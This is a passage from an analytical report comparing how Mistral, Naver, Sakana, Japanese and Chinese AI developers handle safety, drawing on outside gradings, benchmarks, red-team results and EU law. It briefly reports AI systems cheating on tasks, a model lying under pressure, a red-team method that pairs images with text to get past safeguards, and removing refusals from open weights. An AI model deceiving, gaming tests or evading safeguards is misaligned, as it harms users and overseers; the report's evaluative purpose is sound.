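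Those researchers may also be the main source of the safety writing. Four of the five people who wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper held posts at the University of British Columbia, including Jeff Clune, who had co-written a paper on the safety of open-ended AI in 2020, before Sakana was founded. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper does not list Open Philanthropy as a funder, although its safety section cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to shape effective-altruist thinking about AI.

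The papers are therefore poor evidence that a Tokyo company developed these concerns independently. The CUDA correction and the plans for the new laboratory are better evidence about Sakana itself. They show that the company treats cheating by its systems as a serious engineering problem but has not turned the larger worry about control into company policy. This fits the effective-altruist explanation fairly well, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that a young research company publishes papers before it sets policies.

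### NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks

Japan's larger firms are closer to the usual service-level safety. The telecommunications company NTT builds tsuzumi, a family of models small enough for customers to run on their own machines. SoftBank, another telecommunications group, develops the Sarashina models through a subsidiary, and the Tokyo company Preferred Networks makes PLaMo. All three have described how they govern AI in reports for the Hiroshima process, a voluntary G7 scheme.

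Like LG in Korea, these developers need to cover local harms, and much of the practical work therefore concerns the Japanese language. AnswerCarefully, a dataset from a research group at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, pairs about 1,800 sensitive questions with suitable answers. Developers can use it to train or test models. NTT has also offered chakoshi, a filter that checks a model's Japanese inputs and outputs for harmful content.

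Both tools can block some requests for help with serious crimes, but neither is a dangerous-capability evaluation. None of the three firms signed the Seoul commitments. SoftBank almost certainly knows about such evaluations and commitments, since it is one of the largest investors in OpenAI. The safety work these companies have made public focuses on the harms their customers are most likely to encounter, and a governance report does not commit them to withholding a model that proves too dangerous.

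## Outside gradings of companies and their frameworks

Developers choose what to publish, which makes their records hard to compare, but two outside organisations have each graded some of them on a common scale. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and placed Mistral last. SaferAI, the Paris group that helped G42 with its framework, scored twelve published frameworks and placed G42's third and Naver's eleventh. Both graders have links to Jaan Tallinn, one of the main donors to work on AI risk, so their scales may favour companies that share effective altruism's concerns. This possible bias makes some of the scores less reliable, but it can't explain why Mistral ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba.

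### The AI Safety Index

The institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company, and the three Asian companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), are all Chinese. The institute graded no Japanese or Korean developer, so the index provides no evidence about Sakana AI, Naver or LG AI Research.

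Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026, using company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a company survey that Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer. Seven experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. They applied fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against each other. In risk assessment, for example, an F means that a company has no credible assessment, while an A requires state-of-the-art tests and independent review.

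The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute converted their letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
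| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

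Risk assessment covers the tests a company has run on its current models. Existential safety covers its plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The current-harms domain is broader and includes safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, past incidents and military use.

The three leaders are based in the Bay Area or London, as the effective-altruist explanation would predict. But xAI, also based in the Bay Area, received a failing grade and ranked below two Chinese companies. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so this is another case where being near a hub was not enough.

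The leaders have also weakened their commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment that depends on what competitors do. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. Naver's removal of loss of control from its framework is therefore less useful as evidence for the effective-altruist explanation, because companies with many more employees who worry about the danger have retreated too. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, unlike Naver, still test for loss of control and publish results.

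### How Mistral compares with the Chinese companies

Mistral's overall score is only 0.14 below DeepSeek's, which is too small a difference to show that DeepSeek takes safety more seriously. The two have the same letter grade in every domain except current harms. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek 1.02, Z.ai 1.12 and Alibaba 0.98, and did not grade Mistral. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 in the next seven months, though some of that may reflect changes in the index, since the institute added two indicators and the panel lost two members and gained one. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

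The gap of about 0.55 between Mistral and either Z.ai or Alibaba is more convincing because the same panel graded all three at the same time, and Mistral trails Z.ai in three domains and Alibaba in four.

However, Mistral and all three Chinese companies received an F in risk assessment and existential safety, the two domains closest to frontier-safety practice. The institute's staff found no published dangerous-capability evaluations for the DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral models they examined. Z.ai had published a score on a cybersecurity benchmark, but the staff did not regard it as part of a risk assessment. Z.ai also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before release. None of the four companies offered a public reward for finding ways around its models' safeguards.

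Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published tests of whether their models could help with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and xAI had published a shorter set. On this evidence, Mistral looks much more like a Chinese developer than an American one, as the effective-altruist explanation predicts.

In the safety-frameworks domain, Mistral got an F while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, but the reason for the difference is less important. None of the three has published a framework, and reviewers graded Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher because they had dedicated safety teams. Z.ai's team has ten or more technical staff and works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking its models into harmful answers. The difference in grades is therefore mostly about service-level safety.

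The index also predates Mistral's most relevant work. The institute assessed Mistral Large 3 four months before the company gave outside specialists a less restricted version of Large 4. Mistral would probably get some credit in a new assessment for this access and for its cybersecurity results. But it has still published no framework or biological-weapons test, so the improvement might be small.

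### SaferAI's scores for Naver, G42 and Cohere

The best outside evidence about Naver comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by SaferAI staff. It scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not address and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

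The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it expects them to arise. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company accepts and how it would know that a model was approaching that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Google DeepMind | Magic | Naver | Cohere | Median of all twelve |
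|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 22% | 12% | 7% | 7% | 16% |
| Risk analysis | 21% | 28% | 18% | 21% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 27% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 12% | 10% | 18% | 7% | 20% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 18% |

All the scores are low, partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets. They calculated that a framework combining the best provisions of all twelve would score 54%. Naver's 10% is low even among these scores, but it is only one point below that of Magic, a San Francisco start-up.

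Naver came close to the median only in governance, probably because it had named a board committee to make the final decisions. Its low scores elsewhere are consistent with the framework's text, which names no tests or stopping conditions. The study graded the 2024 version. The July 2026 version would probably do worse on risk identification because it has no category for loss of control. It might do better on governance because Naver has since created a safety centre and promised to consult outside experts.

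G42's third place is less impressive because SaferAI helped write the framework it was grading, as the study discloses. The criteria also came from earlier work led by SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. The study gives a quotation and a reason for every score, so readers can check for favouritism, and G42 scored only 24%. But the score is not independent evidence that G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, wrote a better framework than Google DeepMind did.

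The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in the same city backed by Abu Dhabi's government, made the same promise in Seoul as G42 but had published no framework when SaferAI did its study. The promise and the local government were evidently not enough to produce one. SaferAI's help or G42's American partners may explain why G42 published a framework, although the two organisations also have different businesses.

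Five other signatories had failed to publish a framework: Mistral, the American company Inflection AI, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Mistral's record on this point is therefore the same as Zhipu's, and arguably worse than that of Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had never promised to publish a framework.

### Mistral's secrecy

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades companies on how much they disclose about how they build their models, which has little to do with AI catastrophe. Its *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of its December 2025 index, gave Mistral Medium 3 no points on any of the first 26 indicators, which cover data, computing power and energy.

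Mistral would not say where its training data came from, how large the dataset was or which languages it contained. It also disclosed nothing about the pay and working conditions of people who produced data for it. The company says it keeps its datasets and training methods proprietary. A zero can also reflect partial disclosure. Mistral's terms explain when it trains on customers' data, but Stanford CRFM gave no credit for this because the terms do not identify the main sources of such data. Mistral has since released training details for Large 4 that would answer some of the questions about computing power it had left open for Medium 3.

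The report suggests that Mistral is secretive about much more than catastrophic risk. A company that does not disclose its energy use might also run safety tests without publishing them, so the lack of published dangerous-capability evaluations is somewhat weaker evidence about what Mistral does internally than it would be for a company that is otherwise open. Publishing a model's weights also does not make its developer transparent. Anyone can download and test Mistral's open models, but the weights do not show how the company decided that a release was safe.

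### Whether the graders' values decide the result

The graders are not neutral about AI catastrophe. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has given money to SaferAI. One of the institute's reviewers, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and another, Stuart Russell, directs a research centre at Berkeley that works on keeping AI under human control. Many scientists worry about AI catastrophe without being effective altruists. But a company with effective altruists on its staff will probably know what such graders look for, and may be more willing to write it down.

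Three of the index's six domains (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety) deal mainly with severe risks, so half of the overall score depends on them. In the information-sharing domain, companies can also earn credit for completing the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A company could reject that political position and still test its models thoroughly.

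The grading of Cohere's framework may be an example of bias in the other study. Cohere said it left out self-replicating AI, along with nuclear and radiological threats, because studies of their likelihood were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Stelling and colleagues quoted this reason, but Cohere was not among the three companies that scored above 10% for justifying what they had excluded. They may have found the explanation too thin, since it does not show that the dangers are small. Still, a grader who doubted the dangers would probably have given Cohere a higher score.

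The two studies are not independent of each other either. For its safety-frameworks domain, the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers did the grading. If a framework is rated poor in both studies, the two ratings may reflect the same judgement.

Much of this objection applies to using the index as a general measure of responsibility. Someone who thinks dependence on American technology is a greater danger than AI catastrophe could reasonably give Mistral a much better overall grade. The question here is narrower, because measuring frontier-safety practice requires checking whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Graders' values may affect how much a missing test counts, but not whether Mistral has published one.

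The current-harms domain is the least tied to the movement's concerns, so it provides a check. Mistral has an F there, DeepSeek a D-, and Z.ai and Alibaba a C-. The reviewers put particular weight on benchmarks, most of which come from academic groups, and noted that Mistral and DeepSeek had done much worse than the others. Its chief executive's dismissal of talk of AI catastrophe is therefore not the only reason Mistral ranked below the Chinese companies.

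The result does not depend on the current-harms domain alone, either. The institute seems to round down when it converts scores to letters, since xAI's 0.65 became an F even though a D- is worth 0.7. An F can therefore mean any average below 0.7, and a C- any average from 1.7 to just under 2.0. These ranges are enough to estimate each company's average with current harms excluded.

| Company | Overall score | Estimated average of the other five domains |
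|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.64–0.70 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26–0.40 |

Mistral stays well behind Z.ai and Alibaba whether or not current harms are counted. That choice could change its position relative to DeepSeek, which is another reason to treat Mistral and DeepSeek as roughly level.

The check has limits. The current-harms domain mostly measures service-level safety, so a poor grade there is weak evidence of whether Mistral manages severe risks. The domain also partly overlaps with the movement's concerns, because it includes tests from the Center for AI Safety, one of which measures whether models refuse dangerous questions about viruses. The reviewers knew which company they were grading, so a bad impression from one domain could have influenced their grades in another.

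The scores on current harms also complicate the comparison between America and China. Z.ai and Alibaba score only slightly below OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this domain, and above Meta and xAI. The leading American companies have a much larger advantage in risk assessment. Effective-altruist influence could produce this pattern, because it would increase work on severe risks more than work on ordinary product safety. Biased graders could also produce it by grading more strictly on the risks they care about most.

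The underlying evidence suggests that the difference is real. The leading American companies have published long accounts of their tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, while the Chinese companies and Mistral have published little or nothing comparable. Bias may have exaggerated the gap in the grades, but it did not create it. No grading can show whether effective altruists caused the gap.

### Public documents and Chinese regulation

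Both sets of graders relied mainly on what companies had made public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official statements are true, and that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It may therefore underrate a company that does careful work in private. This risk was particularly high for Mistral because it publishes little and did not answer the survey. Z.ai did answer, and the reviewers credited it with some useful procedures for handling incidents.

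A study of frameworks can also overrate a company that makes detailed promises and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though its framework had promised to share evaluation results. Naver has published no results from the evaluations it scheduled in 2024, so even a score of 10% could overstate its practice.

Regulation affects the comparison with China more directly. The institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Watermarking is the clearest example, because Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content. All three received credit for complying, while the institute found no watermarking at Mistral. The institute had given its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so that they would not judge Chinese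 companies only by the voluntary policies common in America. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, leads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

Z.ai and Alibaba may score higher than Mistral because they have to obey stricter rules on content and privacy, and without those rules their scores might be close to Mistral's. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that their managers care more about safety than Mensch does. The effective-altruist explanation is about companies' reasons for what they do, which the index doesn't measure.

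Chinese regulation also seems to help only where it applies. According to the institute, China has no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the assessment of frontier risks, and all three Chinese companies received an F for risk assessment. They label content and have privacy procedures because the state requires it, but they have published little about whether their models could help someone make a weapon. That fits the effective-altruist explanation, since these companies have few people who would demand such tests. It fits a legal explanation equally well, because a government that can make companies label their content could presumably also make them test for dangerous abilities.

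## Counts of research papers and tests of the models

Published research and model tests are easier to check than companies' accounts of their own practices, because outsiders can read the papers and test the models without the developer's help. Mistral does badly on both measures. The Future of Life Institute counts none of Mistral's research as relevant to extreme risks, and Mistral's models usually do worse than American and Chinese ones on tests of harmful requests. The two measures don't always match, since Alibaba and Z.ai have the best scores on two of the main tests but only four papers on extreme risks between them.

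### Research on extreme risks

The Future of Life Institute counted company research up to 31 May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

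To count, work must be "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse". This includes studying what the internal parts of a model compute, developing methods for supervising AI whose work is too complex for people to check unaided, removing dangerous knowledge from trained models, testing for dangerous abilities, and deliberately training models to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Tools and data also count, though companies almost always publish them with a paper.

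The rule leaves out research that mainly makes models more capable, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and model cards (the long reports that accompany models). Research on social bias would not normally qualify either. Leaving out model cards understates the leaders' work, because Anthropic and OpenAI publish most of their weapons and cyberattack tests there.

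Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list for AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks how leading developers handle catastrophic risk. The institute extended it beyond July 2025 and added Mistral, xAI and the Chinese companies. Its staff are therefore more likely to have missed a paper by Mistral than one by Anthropic. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of the 127 entries, so the staff would have had to miss a great many papers to change the overall result.

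Company size does not explain the pattern well. Meta has one of the world's largest AI research groups but only nine entries. Anthropic had seven in 2023, when it was two years old, while Mistral had none by its third year. The concentration of entries in three companies with many links to the effective-altruist hubs is some of the better evidence for the effective-altruist explanation, because a company can't copy a research programme from a template. xAI, also in the Bay Area, is an exception.

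### What Naver and other companies publish

The institute's count covers only one of the five companies in this comparison. It leaves out Naver, for example, which has published a good deal of safety research, mostly about harmful or prejudiced answers in Korean.

In 2023 Naver's researchers released SQuARe, a set of 49,000 sensitive questions with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. They used Naver's language model to help write the questions from real news headlines, and people checked the results. The same year they released KoSBi, which contains 34,000 pairs of contexts and sentences about 72 social groups. Filtering out sentences that a classifier marked as unsafe reduced biased output by about 16 percentage points on average across the models tested.

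Naver and the university KAIST then built KoBBQ, a Korean version of the American bias test BBQ. A typical item might describe an older and a younger customer at a bank, then ask which one struggled with the app. If the passage doesn't include that information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the older customer anyway is relying on a stereotype. KoBBQ has about 76,000 such items.

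Naver's practical work is older than these papers. The company has run a red team since the first half of 2021, according to Asia Business Daily. The team uses tactics such as role-playing and questions with false premises, then feeds the answers and its assessments back into training. In 2024 Naver reported that HyperCLOVA X was safer than its rivals, citing a score of 67.32 that averaged results on truthfulness and bias and did not cover weapons.

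Other Korean companies have done similar work. In 2026 the telecom company KT introduced a benchmark with 14,135 samples on subjects such as rental fraud and the dispute over the Dokdo islands, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. KT used it to test 12 models that handle text and images, including HyperCLOVA X. Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging app, has built a filter that checks users' prompts and a model's answers against categories of risk designed for Korean users.

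Very little of this research would meet the institute's rule. Aleph Alpha's method for tracing answers back to parts of a text might qualify on a generous reading, because it helps explain what a model is doing. Sakana AI's paper on a self-rewriting programming agent discusses loss of control, but its main aim was to make the agent more capable. If the institute had counted all five companies, the other four would probably have had low totals, though perhaps not all zeros.

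### Countries and their companies

A company might publish little on safety because its country has few researchers in the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* offers a rough check. It uses keywords to identify papers at six leading conferences on responsible AI, a category that covers privacy, fairness, explainability, security and safety. In 2025 the conferences accepted 1,521 such papers, 641 of them on security and safety.

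| Country | Responsible-AI papers, 2025 | Papers per million residents (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 812 | 0.6 |
| United States | 394 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 103 | 1.5 |
| Germany | 68 | 0.8 |
| South Korea | 57 | 1.1 |
| Canada | 54 | 1.3 |
| France | At most 29 | At most 0.4 |
| Japan | At most 29 | At most 0.2 |

South Korea produces about as many of these papers per person as the United States, despite its tiny effective-altruist group. China produces more than any other country, yet the three Chinese companies in the institute's count have only four papers on extreme risks in total. A shortage of researchers might partly explain the record in Japan or France, but it cannot explain the record in South Korea or China. If effective altruism has made a difference, it has probably affected which risks researchers study more than how much safety research a country produces.

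These figures are a poor measure of work on severe risks, because a paper on biased loan decisions counts as much as one on deceptive AI. The yearly changes also look suspicious. Stanford HAI counted 788 papers from the United States and 322 from China in 2024. The American total then fell by half in a year, while the overall number rose by 19%. Stanford HAI says China's overtaking the United States is consistent with its lead in AI publishing generally. But research communities rarely change that fast, and a change in how papers were assigned to countries could be partly responsible.

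### How a harmful-output test works

Tests of harmful output mostly follow the procedure that MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes for its AILuminate test. Testers send the model a fixed set of prompts and record its answers. Other AI models then judge which answers break a written standard, for example by encouraging self-harm or helping with a violent crime.

AILuminate grades a model by comparing it with a reference system, which MLCommons bases on two of the safest small open-weight models. Suppose the reference breaks the standard on 100 prompts out of 10,000. A model with 120 violations would get "Good", because its total is between half and one and a half times the reference's. A model with 40 would get "Very Good", and "Excellent" would require fewer than 10.

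MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* rated Mistral's model "Very Good" in French when it ran with a filter. According to Stanford HAI, the model without the filter got "Good". The difference matters for an open-weight model because the filter is a separate program that anyone running the weights themselves can leave out.

AILuminate simulates users with little or moderate knowledge, not experts. Nearly every system did worse in a draft version that included deliberate attempts to get around safeguards, but MLCommons identified the systems only by number. MLCommons has published results for English and French and is developing Chinese and Hindi versions, so AILuminate offers no comparison of Korean and Japanese models in their own languages.

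### Mistral beside American and Chinese models

The best recent comparison is in the appendix to the Future of Life Institute's index, which reports results from May 2026 for most of the companies it graded. The appendix includes HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of five tests, and AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses, using 5,694 requests that violate laws or company policies. It also includes six tests run by the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit.

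Higher scores are better on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. Lower scores are better in the last two columns.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Center for AI Safety average | Dangerous virology questions not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 | 99.5% |
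| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 | 44% |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 | 99.5% |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 | 100% |

Mistral has the worst overall score on all three, but its HELM Safety score is less reliable. HELM Safety includes BBQ, the American bias test, on which Mistral scored 0.14 and Google 0.00. Guessing at random among BBQ's three possible answers would score about 0.33, so both models may have answered in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Mistral's average includes its low score, while Google's seems to leave out the zero. If BBQ were left out for every company, Mistral would average about 0.81, between Z.ai's 0.77 and DeepSeek's 0.89.

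The result is clearer on AIR-Bench, where Mistral's model refused 40% of the requests and the next-lowest models refused 77%. In the category that includes cyberattacks, Mistral's model refused 21% and DeepSeek's 70%. But AIR-Bench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Z.ai's model may have benefited from this, since it had the highest AIR-Bench score but scored only 0.46 on a part of HELM Safety that penalises models for refusing harmless requests. Mistral's model scored 0.94 on that part.

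The Center for AI Safety's tests cover more than refusals. Mistral's model was the most overconfident about its answers to difficult questions and the most likely to lie under pressure. On one measure of harmful behaviour in text-based games, it scored 19.5, which was better than OpenAI's model at 24.4 and DeepSeek's at 26.2.

These results are for Mistral Large 3. Mistral reported a much higher refusal rate for Large 4, but it ran its own tests with different prompts, so that rate cannot be compared directly with the 21%.

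### The Pixtral red-team test

The most alarming outside result on Mistral concerns two older models that handle images as well as text. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) tested them with 200 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 500 about the sexual exploitation of children. Testers turned each request into a combination of text and an image to get around the models' safeguards, and people reviewed the answers. The attempts produced harmful content 68% of the time overall and 90% of the time for the weapons requests.

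The report says in one place that the Mistral models were 40 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce weapons content, and in another that they were 18 times more likely. If Mistral's rate was 90%, the others' would have been about 2% or 5%, which is between 4 and 10 answers out of 200. A few borderline judgements could therefore change the ratio a great deal, though they would affect the 90% figure less.

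Enkrypt AI also had a commercial interest in a striking result, because it sells AI security services and its report recommends the kind of testing, filtering and monitoring that such companies provide. It published two sample prompts with partly redacted answers. These show that the models complied, but not whether the weapons advice was accurate or went beyond what a search engine would find.

Mistral said it had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail, according to Newswav. It also said it was working on such testing with Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. Thorn said it was not then working with Mistral on any red-teaming, though the two were in discussions.

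Enkrypt AI accessed the smaller model through Mistral's own platform, where the company could have blocked harmful answers with a separate filter, so Mistral's open weights do not excuse this result.

### Government tests

Governments have tested a Mistral model on cybersecurity, an ability relevant to severe risk. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise in which national AI safety institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. The institutes then tested Mistral Large on more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 tasks that required it to act as an agent. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute, the tasks drew on established tests such as Cybench, the set of security exercises that Mistral later used to advertise Large 4.

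The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods. The Korean institute's summary lists problems with subjective grading, imperfect translation and automatic evaluation. The exercise is evidence of governments' practice rather than Mistral's, though open weights make such outside testing easier.

South Korea's government published its first safety evaluation of a Korean model in December 2025. Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The business newspaper Edaily described the three models as similar in scale. But the foreign models dated from 2024, so the comparison does not show that Kakao was ahead of Mistral's current work.

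By August 2026 the Korea AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 domestic and foreign models, including some for offensive cyber abilities, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). It had tested none of them before release and had published results only for Kanana. Naver's and LG's models may therefore have undergone dangerous-capability evaluations whose results are unpublished. The institute has reason to run such evaluations, because its *AI Safety Assessment* lists help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight among the risks it considers.

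In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let a government centre test models before launch. xAI's participation shows that governments can get a company that does little safety work of its own to accept some outside testing.

Kakao has also published its own results. Open Source For You's *Kanana-2 Outscores Gemma And Qwen On AI Safety* reports that two of Kakao's small models each scored 0.70 on AssurAI, a Korean-language test. Google's Gemma scored 0.68 and 0.66 in the two comparisons, and Alibaba's Qwen scored 0.58 and 0.62. Kakao helped create the test and, as Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* notes, ran it on its own platform. The results are therefore not independent, and neither are those from LG's in-house test.

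### Refusals, dangerous abilities and open weights

A low refusal rate is good evidence of weak safeguards. If a model answers most harmful requests, its developer either did not train it to refuse them or tried and failed. But the rate does not measure how much harm the answers could do. A weak model might agree to help design a pathogen and produce nonsense, while a stronger one might refuse 99 such requests out of 100 and give a competent answer to the other.

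Evaluators therefore try to keep refusals from affecting the results of dangerous-capability tests. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI have all run some of these tests on versions of their models that refuse fewer requests or none.

Refusal rates are also a poor guide to which companies do this work. Alibaba's model had the highest HELM Safety score and Z.ai's the highest AIR-Bench score, yet both companies received an F for risk assessment. Google's model refused almost none of the dangerous virology questions and xAI's refused more than half, even though Google DeepMind publishes extensive tests for biological risk. Mistral's low scores are therefore strong evidence of poor service-level safety but only weak evidence about its work on severe risks. Its missing framework and lack of relevant research are better evidence about that work.

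An open-weight model's refusal rate applies only to the copy that the developer released. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai published the full weights of the flagship models that the institute assessed, and included no safeguards designed to resist tampering.

If Mistral trained its next model to refuse as often as Anthropic's, ordinary users would be safer, and a careless attacker might give up. But a capable attacker would only need to train the refusals out first.

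## What European, Korean and Japanese law requires

If governments can make companies work on severe risks without effective altruists on the staff, the effect should be clearest where the law requires such work. The European Union requires it of companies at a scale that its own developers have reached. Mistral probably came under those rules with Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, and it may have a safety framework that only EU officials have read. South Korea imposes a similar duty, but its threshold is so high that probably no Korean model meets it. Japan imposes no such duty.

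### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act sets basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations must document them and respect EU copyright law. Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model physically and digitally secure.

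A developer must notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they sometimes have to do this before training has finished. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The law firm Steptoe notes that the duties continue to apply if the Commission rejects the argument.

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice explains how to assess a systemic risk, which the Act does not. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. The code requires companies to always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber abilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Naver dropped loss of control from its framework in July 2026, which a signatory with a model above the threshold could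 not do.

For each danger, the company works out how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and serious the harm would be. It compares the result with risk tiers it defined beforehand. Suppose a company has decided not to release a model that can guide a novice through most of the steps in making a pathogen. If tests put a new model slightly below that level, the company must still allow for abilities the testers missed and for users who get around the safeguards. It then adds protection and repeats the assessment, or holds the model back.

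The company describes this procedure in a framework and applies it to each model in a separate report for the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must also show who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who monitors it and who checks that the whole process works. The Future of Life Institute found no such information in Mistral's public documents.

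Companies still choose how much risk they will accept. CSET thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, partly because a company that has fixed its limits in advance can't loosen them just before a launch. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that companies partly set themselves, and that companies don't have to disclose judgements such as when to stop testing.

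### Which European models are covered

The European Commission lists Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere as signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Sakana AI, Naver, LG, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

The Commission records no limit on Aleph Alpha's signature, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the company planned to endorse only the transparency and copyright chapters because it had moved away from frontier models. The difference doesn't matter in practice if none of its models reaches the threshold.

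By a standard rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token of training data. Dividing 10²⁵ by six times the number of active parameters therefore gives the approximate number of training tokens above which a model would exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

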